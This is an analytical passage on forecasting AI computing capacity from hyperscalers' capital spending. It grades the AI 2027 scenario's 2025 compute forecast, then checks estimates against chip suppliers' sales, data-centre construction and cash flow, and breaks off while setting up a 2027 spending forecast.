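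If a company spends $100 billion in a calendar year and puts half of it into AI servers at $25,000 per H100-equivalent, it buys 2 million H100-equivalents. If it buys them evenly through the year and takes three months to install each one, 1.5 million will be running by the end of December.

| Term | Usual evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | Guidance, corrected for past errors | About 17% early in the year, a few per cent by October |
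| Share spent on AI servers | Companies' splits between equipment and buildings, and Nvidia's sales | Up to a factor of two in the case below |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | Server prices and the mix of chips | Perhaps 10–20% for companies that buy from Nvidia, much more for Google |
| Delay | Installation times at cloud companies | Half a quarter to two quarters |

### The AI 2027 forecast for 2025

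The compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, applied this formula to five companies. For four of them, Dean estimated how much of their announced 2025 spending would go to AI servers. To do this, Dean divided the research firm Omdia's estimate of each company's 2024 spending on AI servers by the company's total spending, then raised that share for 2025.

| Company | Announced for 2025 | Server share, 2024 | Assumed share, 2025 | Spending on AI servers | Cost per H100-equivalent | Capacity added |
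|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn | 55% | 70% | $56bn | $23,000 | 2.4 million |
| Alphabet | $75bn | 42% | 58% | $44bn | $20,000 | 2.2 million |
| Amazon | $100bn | 33% | 48% | $48bn | $22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65bn | 50% | 54% | $35bn | $22,000 | 1.6 million |
| xAI | – | – | – | $30bn | $23,000 | 1.3 million |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no capex guidance. Dean took its $30 billion from an interview and treated all of it as spending on servers.

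The assumed costs were much lower than in 2024, when every company except Alphabet paid $36,000–39,000 per H100-equivalent. Alphabet paid about $22,000 because it used its own TPUs. Dean expected the other companies to nearly close the gap as newer chips delivered more computing power per dollar.

The assumed server shares imply that nearly all the extra spending would go to AI servers. Microsoft's total spending was forecast to rise by $24 billion and its AI server spending by $25 billion. For Amazon, both figures were $22 billion, and for Alphabet they were $23 billion and $22 billion. Only Meta was forecast to spend much of its increase on buildings and other items, with $15 billion of the extra $25 billion going to AI servers.

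### How the forecast turned out

Together the five companies added about 9.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 6% less than the 9.7 million Dean forecast. The forecast was close because large errors for individual companies cancelled out.

| Company | Spending: announced and actual | Capacity added: forecast and estimated | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn, about $110bn | 2.4 million, about 2.0 million | Server share too high, spending too low |
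| Alphabet | $75bn, $91bn | 2.2 million, 3.6 million | Cost per unit too high |
| Amazon | $100bn, $130–140bn | 2.2 million, about 1.6 million | Server share too high, spending too low |
| Meta | $65bn, $72bn | 1.6 million, 1.5 million | Small errors that cancelled out |
| xAI | $30bn, not known | 1.3 million, 0.4 million | Spending too high |

Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet's stock of AI chips grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Meta's from 829,000 to 2.31 million. For xAI, it counts the capacity in operation, which rose from 203,000 to 635,000. Amazon's spending is the $413 billion that Quartz (2026) gives for the four large companies minus the spending of the other three, so the figure depends on how Microsoft's leases are counted.

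The capacity figures for Microsoft and Amazon are rougher. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute tripled that year, so Nvidia probably made about two thirds of those sales in 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, which suggests that Microsoft bought about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 2 million after adding its AMD chips and allowing for a bulk discount. Amazon's 9% share of Nvidia's revenue comes to about 0.8 million, and its own Trainium2 chips add up to 0.9 million more.

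Dean's price for Nvidia hardware was about right. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was around $200 billion in 2025, or $23,000 for each H100-equivalent it sold. Buyers probably paid slightly more, because the companies that assemble the servers add their own costs.

Microsoft's part of that revenue was about $42 billion, or 38% of its capex. Including other server parts and AMD chips would raise the share, but probably not above half, whereas Dean had assumed 70%. Microsoft also spent more than Dean assumed, which offset much of the error. The $80 billion was Microsoft's plan for AI data centres in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, but Dean used it for the calendar year, when the company's total capex was about $110 billion.

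Amazon's result has a similar explanation. At Dean's price, 1.6 million H100-equivalents would cost $35 billion, about a quarter of the company's capex instead of the assumed 48%. AI servers would have made up 45% of Meta's capex instead of 54%, but Meta also spent 11% more than it had announced, so the forecast was nearly correct.

Dean's figure of $20,000 per H100-equivalent was too high for Alphabet. Even if Alphabet spent the full 58% of its capex on AI servers, it paid less than $15,000. About 2.8 million of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents it added came from TPUs. According to Epoch AI, Alphabet spent $12–13 billion on the TPU chips, which is less than $5,000 per H100-equivalent before the cost of building them into servers. Dean had assumed that Alphabet's cost advantage would almost disappear, but it remained large.

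At $23,000 each, the capacity that xAI added would have cost about $10 billion, a third of what Dean assumed. Delay explains some of the difference, since another 110,000 Nvidia chips, equal to about 278,000 H100s, came online by April 2026. Even with those chips, xAI would have reached only about half the forecast, so the interview figure was a poor substitute for guidance in this case.

If Dean had kept the 2024 server shares and changed nothing else, the forecasts for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have been 1.9 million, 1.5 million and 1.5 million, all within about 10% of the later estimates. The close match would have been partly luck, because the companies spent more than they had announced, and forecasts using their actual spending with the 2024 shares would have been too high for all three. The comparison also can't settle small differences, because Epoch AI's figures for Microsoft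 rely mainly on analysts' estimates from 2024, and it raised its estimate of Meta's purchases partly because Meta's capex had grown.

Dean also used chip production to forecast the world's total stock at the end of 2025. His forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents was about 10% below the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of its own scenario, AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be mostly on pace. The possible exception was the largest training run, since its best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. More chips therefore don't necessarily mean larger training runs within the same year.

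### Renting a gigawatt and building one

Forecasters have to divide capex by the cost of building a gigawatt, not by the $10–13 billion it costs to rent one for a year. The host of Patel's March 2026 interview divided $600 billion by the rental cost and got nearly 50 gigawatts, when only about 20 were coming online that year.

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the investment firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates up to $47 billion for data centres with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

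| Estimate | Computing equipment | Buildings, power and the rest | Total per gigawatt | What $600bn would build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $20bn | $15bn | $35bn | 17 GW |
| Epoch AI | $30bn | $14bn | $44bn | 14 GW |
| Foxconn | $32bn | $15bn | $47bn | 13 GW |
| Nvidia | $35–43bn | $15–17bn | $50–60bn | 10–12 GW |

Bernstein's split comes from its cost per rack of servers, which is $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for infrastructure. Foxconn's comes from its 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. All four estimates put buildings and power at about $15 billion, so they differ almost entirely in the cost of computing equipment. Newer systems cost more per gigawatt but also do more computing per gigawatt. The estimates may also differ in whether they count the power drawn by the whole site or only by its servers, which draw less.

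These costs are consistent with the rent. Epoch AI converts a purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that the owner must earn back each year to cover the purchase and a normal return over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. The $30 billion of servers and networking in the table therefore costs $7.2 billion a year, and the $14 billion of buildings costs $1.8 billion, for a total of $9 billion a year.

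Epoch AI's separate model of yearly costs, which uses some newer prices and includes electricity, gives $8.5 billion. A landlord who charges $10–13 billion would keep 15–35% of the rent as profit. That profit depends heavily on how long the servers last. If they last only three years, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion, and the landlord makes no profit even at the highest rent.

The rental price is the right one for converting a developer's cloud bill into capacity. OpenAI expected its compute to cost $50 billion in 2026, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited by Epoch AI. In August, Patel gave a more recent rental range of $10–15 billion a gigawatt in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. At that price, $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.3 to 5 gigawatts over the year. Dividing the $50 billion by the building cost instead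 would give about one gigawatt, less than OpenAI had when the year began.

Rents can also rise when building costs haven't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Patel estimates that some developers were paying as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost their owners $1.40. Such an increase is evidence of scarcity, and a forecaster who raised the purchase cost by the same 30% would underestimate how much computing capacity a hyperscaler's capex buys.

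Using the building cost leaves a smaller gap, with $600 billion enough to build only 10–17 gigawatts when about 20 were on the way. The $600 billion came from four companies, while the 20 gigawatts covered everyone building in America, including Oracle, SpaceX and neoclouds. When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, the landlord may also pay for the building. Some of the capacity opening in 2026 had been paid for in 2025.

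### Delays between paying and computing

Hyperscalers pay for some things years before they use them. Patel said that, besides its deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, Google was spending part of its 2026 capex on data-centre construction for 2027 and down payments on electricity contracts, but didn't say how much went to each. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so companies spend much of the money for buildings at least a year before the servers start.

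Because of these early payments, dividing a year's capex by the cost per gigawatt can overstate the capacity added that year. Suppose a company adds 10 gigawatts this year and 15 next year, and pays for buildings and power a year ahead. At Epoch AI's building costs, it spends $300 billion on this year's servers and $210 billion on next year's buildings. Dividing the $510 billion total by $44 billion per gigawatt gives 11.6 gigawatts, 16% more than the 10 it adds.

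The error disappears when growth stops. If the company planned to add 10 gigawatts again next year, its capex would be $440 billion, or 14% lower, although it would still add 10 gigawatts this year. A cut in capex can therefore come a year or more before a fall in the capacity a company adds.

Chips also take time to install after delivery. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from CoreWeave, which reported that chips began earning money about three months after delivery in early 2025, and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Estimates of how many chips are running are sensitive to this delay because chip sales are growing so fast. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

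Assuming the same delay for every chip can give a misleading estimate of how many are running. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start almost immediately. If the world's stock of chips triples every year, 56% of all chips would be running at any time. Applying the one-year delay to every chip would give only 33%.

Technical problems can lengthen the delay between receiving chips and running them for the whole industry at once. In early 2025, overheating held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them. The delay will matter less if growth slows. With a one-quarter delay, about 76% of delivered chips are running if the total number delivered triples each year, compared with about 84% if it doubles.

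### Updating the terms for 2026

Alphabet puts about 65% of its capex into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. Microsoft's split is similar. From October to December 2025, about 67% of its $37.5 billion of capex went to short-lived assets, mainly computing equipment, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Record Two Quarters That Reset Expectations*.

Epoch AI's analysis of Microsoft's balance sheet implies that IT equipment made up about 64% of the physical assets Microsoft bought in the second half of 2025, if all the assets it retired were IT equipment. The analysis itself gives a lower share because it measures growth after subtracting retired equipment, most of it old servers. By that measure, Microsoft's physical assets grew by $68 billion, with 57% of the growth in IT equipment and 39% in buildings. Epoch AI's figures imply that Microsoft retired about $13 billion of assets. Adding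 these back gives about $52 billion of IT equipment out of $81 billion of new assets.

A forecaster who put 65% into the formula would still repeat the mistake in the AI 2027 forecast, because servers and networking include ordinary cloud machines, storage and replacements for old equipment. AI servers made up somewhere between 38% and 50% of Microsoft's capex in 2025. The AI share has probably grown since then, but the companies don't publish it, so a range of 40–55% for 2026 is safer than a single figure.

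The cost per H100-equivalent has both risen and fallen. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. The improvement is much larger in some years. In 2025, the compute added worldwide grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers' capex grew about 70%, so each dollar of capex bought roughly 59% more computing than in 2024.

In 2026, component prices worked against that improvement. Microsoft estimated that higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of its $190 billion plan. The same plan would otherwise have cost $165 billion, so this is a price rise of about 15%. Memory is probably the main cause. In March, Patel said memory would take about 30% of the big technology companies' capex in 2026, though that figure is rough because Nvidia adds its own margin to the memory it resells. At that share, a 50% increase in memory prices raises the average price of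 what the companies buy by 15%.

The effect of a price rise on capacity is a division:

growth in capacity = growth in spending ÷ growth in prices

If a company spends 60% more and prices rise by 15%, it gets 1.60 ÷ 1.15 = 1.39 times as much, or 39% more. Subtracting 15 from 60 would give 45%, which is too high. This assumes the company buys the same kind of chips in both years. If the chips also become 30% more cost-effective, computing capacity grows by a factor of 1.39 × 1.30, an increase of about 81%. Without the price rise, capacity would have more than doubled.

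In March 2026, Patel expected memory to stay expensive, with little relief before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers built few new factories after losing money in 2023, and factories take about two years to build. A forecaster should check current contract prices before applying his view to 2027.

Microsoft's 2026 capex of about $185 billion, as the company defined capex in April, buys roughly 3.6–5.0 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that 40–55% of the total goes to AI servers and that each H100-equivalent costs $20,300, which is the 2025 price of $23,000 raised by 15% and divided by 1.30. If the server share were 65%, the total would be 5.9 million. The 3.6–5.0 million estimate is about twice what Microsoft added in 2025. Most of the servers it buys in the last months of 2026 will start running in 2027.

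### From the owner's capacity to the developer's

An AI developer owned by a hyperscaler can use only some of its parent company's chips. Epoch AI first excludes chips that aren't running yet and then estimates how much of the rest goes to the developer.

| End of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
| Share running | 69% | 74% |
| Running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
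| Share for the company's AI developer | 46% | 52% |
| Available to the developer | 1.58 million | 0.89 million, or about 1.0 million with rented capacity |

Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, because businesses access them through the cloud, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Those percentages average to 46% of the total, but both involve a lot of guesswork, and DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's 52% also involves a lot of guesswork, because Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

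OpenAI owned almost none of the chips it used, but Epoch AI can estimate its computing capacity in two ways. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion implies 1.64 million. Google owned nearly three times as much capacity as OpenAI used, but DeepMind and OpenAI probably had similar amounts available. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million, is less certain because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

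Ownership became a worse guide to how much computing capacity a developer can use in 2026, when SpaceX, which now owns xAI, began renting out its data centres. By the middle of the year, its two main sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had rented at least 280,000 of them, which left up to 1.1 million for SpaceX's own models. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 more from October. A forecaster who credited xAI with everything SpaceX owned would count Anthropic's rented capacity twice when adding Anthropic's total.

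Growth in a developer's compute equals growth in the world's compute stock multiplied by growth in the developer's share of it. Dean expected the leading developer's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, assuming that the stock would grow 2.25-fold and the developer's share 1.5-fold. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold while the world's stock tripled, so its share grew 1.5-fold, as Dean had assumed. The forecast was too low only because the world's stock grew faster than expected.

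OpenAI and Anthropic's share of new capacity is higher than their share of all capacity. They used 15–20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and Patel expected them to take about 30% of what the industry added in 2026. If total AI compute triples again, they would have about 26% of it at the end of 2026. If they take 45% of new capacity in 2027 and the total doubles, their share would reach about 36%.

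This growth in share has a limit. Epoch AI calculates that if the two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's, so forecasts for the end of the decade should not extend their recent growth rates.

Developers also divide their compute between serving customers and building new models. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, which Epoch AI puts at around 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is a better starting figure than the full 1.74 million for forecasting how fast new models will improve.

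## Checking the estimate against suppliers, power and finance

Forecasters can check three parts of an estimate built from hyperscalers' guidance. They can use chip suppliers' sales to check the share of capex that goes to AI servers, construction records to check when those servers can start running, and the hyperscalers' cash flow to check whether spending can keep growing.

### Chip suppliers' sales

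Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $210 billion on capex from July to September 2026. If AI servers made up 40–55% of that, the range used in the previous section, the four companies spent $84–116 billion on them.

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October, up 110% from a year earlier. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of that, according to a summary of the company's 8-K (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Broadcom, which develops custom AI chips with Google, OpenAI and others, forecast $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue for roughly the same months (24/7 Wall St., *Broadcom Q3 2026*, 2026). Nvidia's hyperscale revenue and Broadcom's forecast add up to about $82 billion, or 39% of the four companies' capex.

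That total needs corrections in both directions. It leaves out AMD's chips, Amazon's own chips, the memory that Broadcom's customers buy separately, and the cost of assembling servers. But it includes Broadcom's sales to OpenAI and Anthropic, and perhaps some Nvidia sales to other large cloud companies. These corrections partly cancel out, so the check supports a server share of about 40–50%. A share of 65% would have required $137 billion of AI servers, far more than the suppliers' sales suggest.

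A forecast based only on hyperscalers would miss much of the market. Nvidia's other data-centre customers, which include neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion of its products, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. The growth rates imply that these customers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from 31% to 44%. Some of that equipment still serves hyperscalers.

Sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71% over the same year, while the four companies' capex grew by 84%, according to Fitzgerald. Higher memory prices and the shift to custom chips could easily explain the difference.

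### What suppliers expect next

The table shows each supplier's latest results and outlook. Broadcom's results come from Xinhua's *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand* (2026), and TSMC's come from 郑栩彤's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). TSMC's October guidance comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and Nvidia's longer-term outlook comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

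| Supplier | Latest result | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $107.6bn of data-centre revenue, up 110% | Total revenue of $130bn next quarter, and growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028 |
| Broadcom | $16.7bn of AI chip revenue in the quarter to 2 August, up 221% | $21.7bn next quarter |
| TSMC | $46.7bn of total revenue in July to September, up 41% | Revenue growth of about 44% in 2026, with capex of $60–64bn |

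Nvidia's revenue outlook of $130 billion for next quarter is 12% above its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. But next quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would rise by only about 4%. Alphabet's capex has to rise by 33% in the last quarter of the year, and Meta's by 55%, to reach the middle of their 2026 guidance. Nvidia's outlook shows no sign of jumps that large.

Broadcom's forecast of a 30% increase fits Alphabet better, because most of the computing capacity Alphabet adds comes from its own TPUs, which Broadcom helps make. Meta could still reach its range by spending more on buildings or by paying for chips that arrived in the autumn, but the supplier evidence is another reason to expect it to finish near the bottom of that range. Suppliers can also guide too low, as TSMC did for July to September, when its revenue beat the top of its range by almost $1 billion.

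The outlook for Nvidia's fiscal 2028 gives a rough check on the 2027 estimate, since that fiscal year runs from February 2027 to January 2028. If Nvidia's revenue grew by 20% between the first and second quarters of fiscal 2027, as it did between the second and third, revenue for that year would be about $420 billion. Growth of 75% in fiscal 2028 would raise it to about $740 billion, of which hyperscalers would account for about $385 billion at the current mix of customers.

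Nvidia's latest sales to hyperscalers equalled 29% of the four companies' capex. At the same ratio, the four companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027. If hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from 56% to 45%, their spending would be about $1.1 trillion. Both estimates exceed the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald considers likely. But they may overstate the growth in computing capacity, because rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

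### Why suppliers are only partly independent

When Microsoft plans to buy more chips, the same order can raise its capex guidance, Nvidia's sales outlook and TSMC's production plan. If Microsoft cancels the order, all three fall. Agreement among them is therefore good evidence that the order exists, but weak evidence that Microsoft will still want the chips in a year.

On TSMC's July earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He said chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC makes its own judgement before it builds. TSMC's capex therefore reflects a discounted version of its customers' plans, which makes it more useful than the total of their orders.

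TSMC raised its 2026 capex range from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion in July. In October it kept that range while raising its revenue forecast. Most of this spending pays for output in later years, so the unchanged range is not a sign of weaker demand. TSMC also said in October that it expected to spend significantly more in 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years.

Nvidia's supply commitments are stronger evidence than its sales outlook, because the company could lose money on them if customers cancelled. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% next quarter, so each dollar of sales would cost it about 28 cents to produce. At that rate, $740 billion of sales would cost about $210 billion. The commitments would cover nearly twice that, though some of them may run for several years.

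Shilov puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers. If part of that money helps customers pay for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of what those customers could afford on their own.

### Production limits

A forecaster can learn from suppliers, but not from buyers' budgets, how many chips the industry can make. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more processor wafers. This suggests that packaging was a tighter limit than processor production, so counting only processors would overestimate the number of finished AI chips.

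Memory is also in short supply, and Dylan Patel expected little relief before late 2027. FactSet reports that demand for high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory packaged with AI chips, exceeds supply, and that the shortage has raised the prices of other kinds of memory. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to its customers, but that its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the shortage could delay their use of its chips.

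New factories will add little to chip output in 2027. 张雅琦's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, gives the planned start dates for the company's new 3-nanometre factories.

| Factory | Planned start of mass production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, an additional factory | First half of 2028 |
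| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Chips from the Arizona factory are unlikely to reach data centres before 2028, since they still have to be packaged, assembled and installed. For 2027, TSMC depends mainly on existing factories, converting older equipment, and its newer 2-nanometre process, whose capacity it expects to more than double. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow.

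When suppliers can't make more chips, buyers who try to spend more can only pay higher prices or wait for later deliveries. Supply is an imprecise check on a spending estimate, though, because TSMC doesn't publish how many AI chips it can package, and its statements show only that capacity is limited.

### Whether the data centres are being built

Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track the construction, power and computing capacity of AI data centres. By September 2026 its database covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

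A forecaster can start with the permit, which shows what the owner has asked to build, and then look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections in images taken months apart. The largest sites take so long to build that most of those due to open in 2027 should already show construction at the end of 2026. If a company has announced a gigawatt for next summer and the land is still empty, the forecaster should move it to a later year.

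The database can also be used to check assumptions about chip efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. Those records have therefore grown about 2.3 times and 3.3 times a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by roughly 40% a year. An estimate that requires much faster improvement is probably too high.

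Physical evidence can also keep a forecaster from assuming that flagship data centres are similar in size. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Suppliers check construction themselves because they don't want their chips to sit unused. Tan said in September that Broadcom could "ship significantly more", but that its outlook allowed for a shortage of finished sites. He expected to ship leading AI companies $350 billion of AI chips in two years, for 30 gigawatts of capacity, but warned that some of that capacity might not be running by then. Converting Broadcom's sales directly into running capacity would therefore count some of it too early.

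TSMC was more optimistic. In October Wei said that it had sent teams to check construction and power at US data centres, that the feedback was good, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft lowered its capex guidance because third parties had delivered capacity late. One explanation that fits all three statements is that hyperscalers' own sites are mostly on schedule, while rented sites and those for newer developers are more often late. This is a reason to check owned and rented capacity separately.

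The main weakness of physical tracking is incomplete coverage, since more than half of the world's AI compute is missing from Epoch AI's database. Images also can't show how many chips are inside a finished building. They are most useful for showing that a site can't be running yet.

### Capex and cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' cash capex with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series, using quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

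If capex grows 70% a year and operating cash flow grows 23%, capex as a share of operating cash flow grows about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38). That share would be 72% one year before capex equals operating cash flow and 138% one year after.

| Company | When capex passes cash flow on trend | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already passed | Already negative by July, on a different fiscal calendar |
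| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Negative |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Positive |

Fitzgerald's totals suggest that the combined trend was about right. Free cash flow for the four companies other than Oracle fell from $150.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026 to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September. That $88 billion fall is the difference between the July to September quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 quarter could have been positive only if the 2025 quarter brought in more than $88 billion, but the average quarter in 2025 brought in about $52 billion. If the 2025 quarter was average, the four companies' combined free cash flow was about −$36 billion in July to September 2026.

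The projected dates for individual companies were less accurate. Free cash flow turned negative earlier than each company's trend implied, by at least two quarters at Alphabet and by a year at Meta.

One quarter of negative free cash flow doesn't show that a company has crossed permanently. Alphabet's result included payment of a European Commission fine and the cost of parts for TPU systems it sells. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year, so its free cash flow may turn positive again. Epoch AI found that adjusting for seasonality delayed the combined crossing by about a quarter, and that the crossing date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026 depending on where the cash-flow trend started. It did not try to predict how much extra cash the new data centres would generate.

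### Borrowing and share sales

Capex can keep growing after it passes cash flow if companies borrow or sell shares. If Epoch AI's trends continue, the hyperscalers would need outside money for about 28% of their capex a year after that point. They already borrow on that scale, with new debt equal to 32% of capex in the twelve months to mid-2026, up from 9% in fiscal 2024, according to FactSet.

The stronger companies could borrow more. Four of the five have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Alphabet also sold shares in an $84.75 billion offering, priced in June. Only $44.75 billion of that was for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards.

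Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading AI developers' compute growth. Broadcom's partnership with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone supports that conclusion. According to Millward, the partnership aims to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and in June it closed its first $35 billion in financing, for a one-gigawatt Anthropic project already under way.

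At the same price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, about as much as the five hyperscalers' combined debt in mid-2026. The June deal shows that investors will pay for the first gigawatt, but it is much weaker evidence that they will pay for the other 19.

Relying on outside money also makes spending easier to disrupt. A company that spends its own cash can keep building through a bad year if its managers want to, but one that borrows also has to persuade lenders. In July the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to one level above speculative grade, citing rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Investors' orders for a recent $25 billion Amazon bond were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times for its issue in March. Trouble at OpenAI or Anthropic could make lenders more cautious about several hyperscalers at once.

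Estimates of the funding gap are rough. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an Arete Research estimate that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash. The spending total looks low if it starts in 2026, because guidance for 2026 plus spending in 2027 at the July-to-September rate would reach nearly $1.6 trillion by the end of 2027.

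Lack of money is unlikely to stop Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft from spending as planned in 2027, because they are profitable and have little debt for their size. It is a more serious risk for Oracle and neoclouds. The risk grows for all of them with each year of borrowing, so finance should affect the low end of a 2028 forecast more than the central estimate for 2027.

### What to change when a check disagrees

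A forecaster should first adjust the part of the estimate that the check measures. The amounts in this table are rules of thumb.

| Disagreement | What to change | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' sales don't fit the assumed share spent on AI servers | The server share | To the share that sales imply, within 40–55% |
| The estimate needs more chips than suppliers can make | The number of chips | Down to suppliers' output, with the rest moved to the next year |
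| Construction is late | The date capacity starts running | By the observed delay, for the affected sites only |
| Lenders become more cautious | The lower end of the spending range | By half of the part that depends on outside money |

Suppose a fifth of the capacity planned for 2027 is at sites running six months late. If those sites were due to open evenly through the year, half of their capacity, or 10% of all the capacity planned for 2027, would move into 2028. In the finance case, if a company relies on outside money for 28% of its capex, the low estimate should fall by 14% of capex.

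If suppliers' sales still don't fit after the server share has reached the end of its range, the capex figure itself may be wrong. The forecaster can then move it part of the way towards the figure that suppliers' sales imply:

share of the gap to move = g² ÷ (g² + s²)

Here g is the typical error of guidance and s is the typical error of the supplier-based figure, both on the logarithmic scale used earlier. The formula gives more weight to the source with the smaller error. A reasonable guess for s is 0.20, because the server share alone is so uncertain.

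| Date of guidance | Typical error of guidance | Share of the gap to move |
|---|---|---|
| First figure of the year | 0.19 | 47% |
| July | about 0.05 | 6% |
| October | about 0.04 | 4% |

If corrected February guidance gives $212 billion and suppliers' sales imply $250 billion, the combined estimate is about $230 billion. The same gap in October would move the estimate by less than $2 billion. The formula for combining them assumes that the two errors are independent, which they aren't, so the forecaster shouldn't narrow the range much when the sources agree. By late 2026, supplier evidence should barely change a company's spending forecast for that year. It deserves much more weight for 2027, because the companies' guidance does not yet cover that year in dollars.

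## Building and scoring a forecast for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will probably pay about $1.1 trillion in cash for property and equipment in calendar 2027, with an 80% interval from $860 billion to $1.4 trillion. None of the four companies has given a figure for that year, so this forecast, as of early December 2026, relies on their 2026 guidance, a trend line, and estimates from banks and research firms.

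### Wording the question

Nobody can score a forecast unless its wording fixes the companies, the measure, the filings and the date.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
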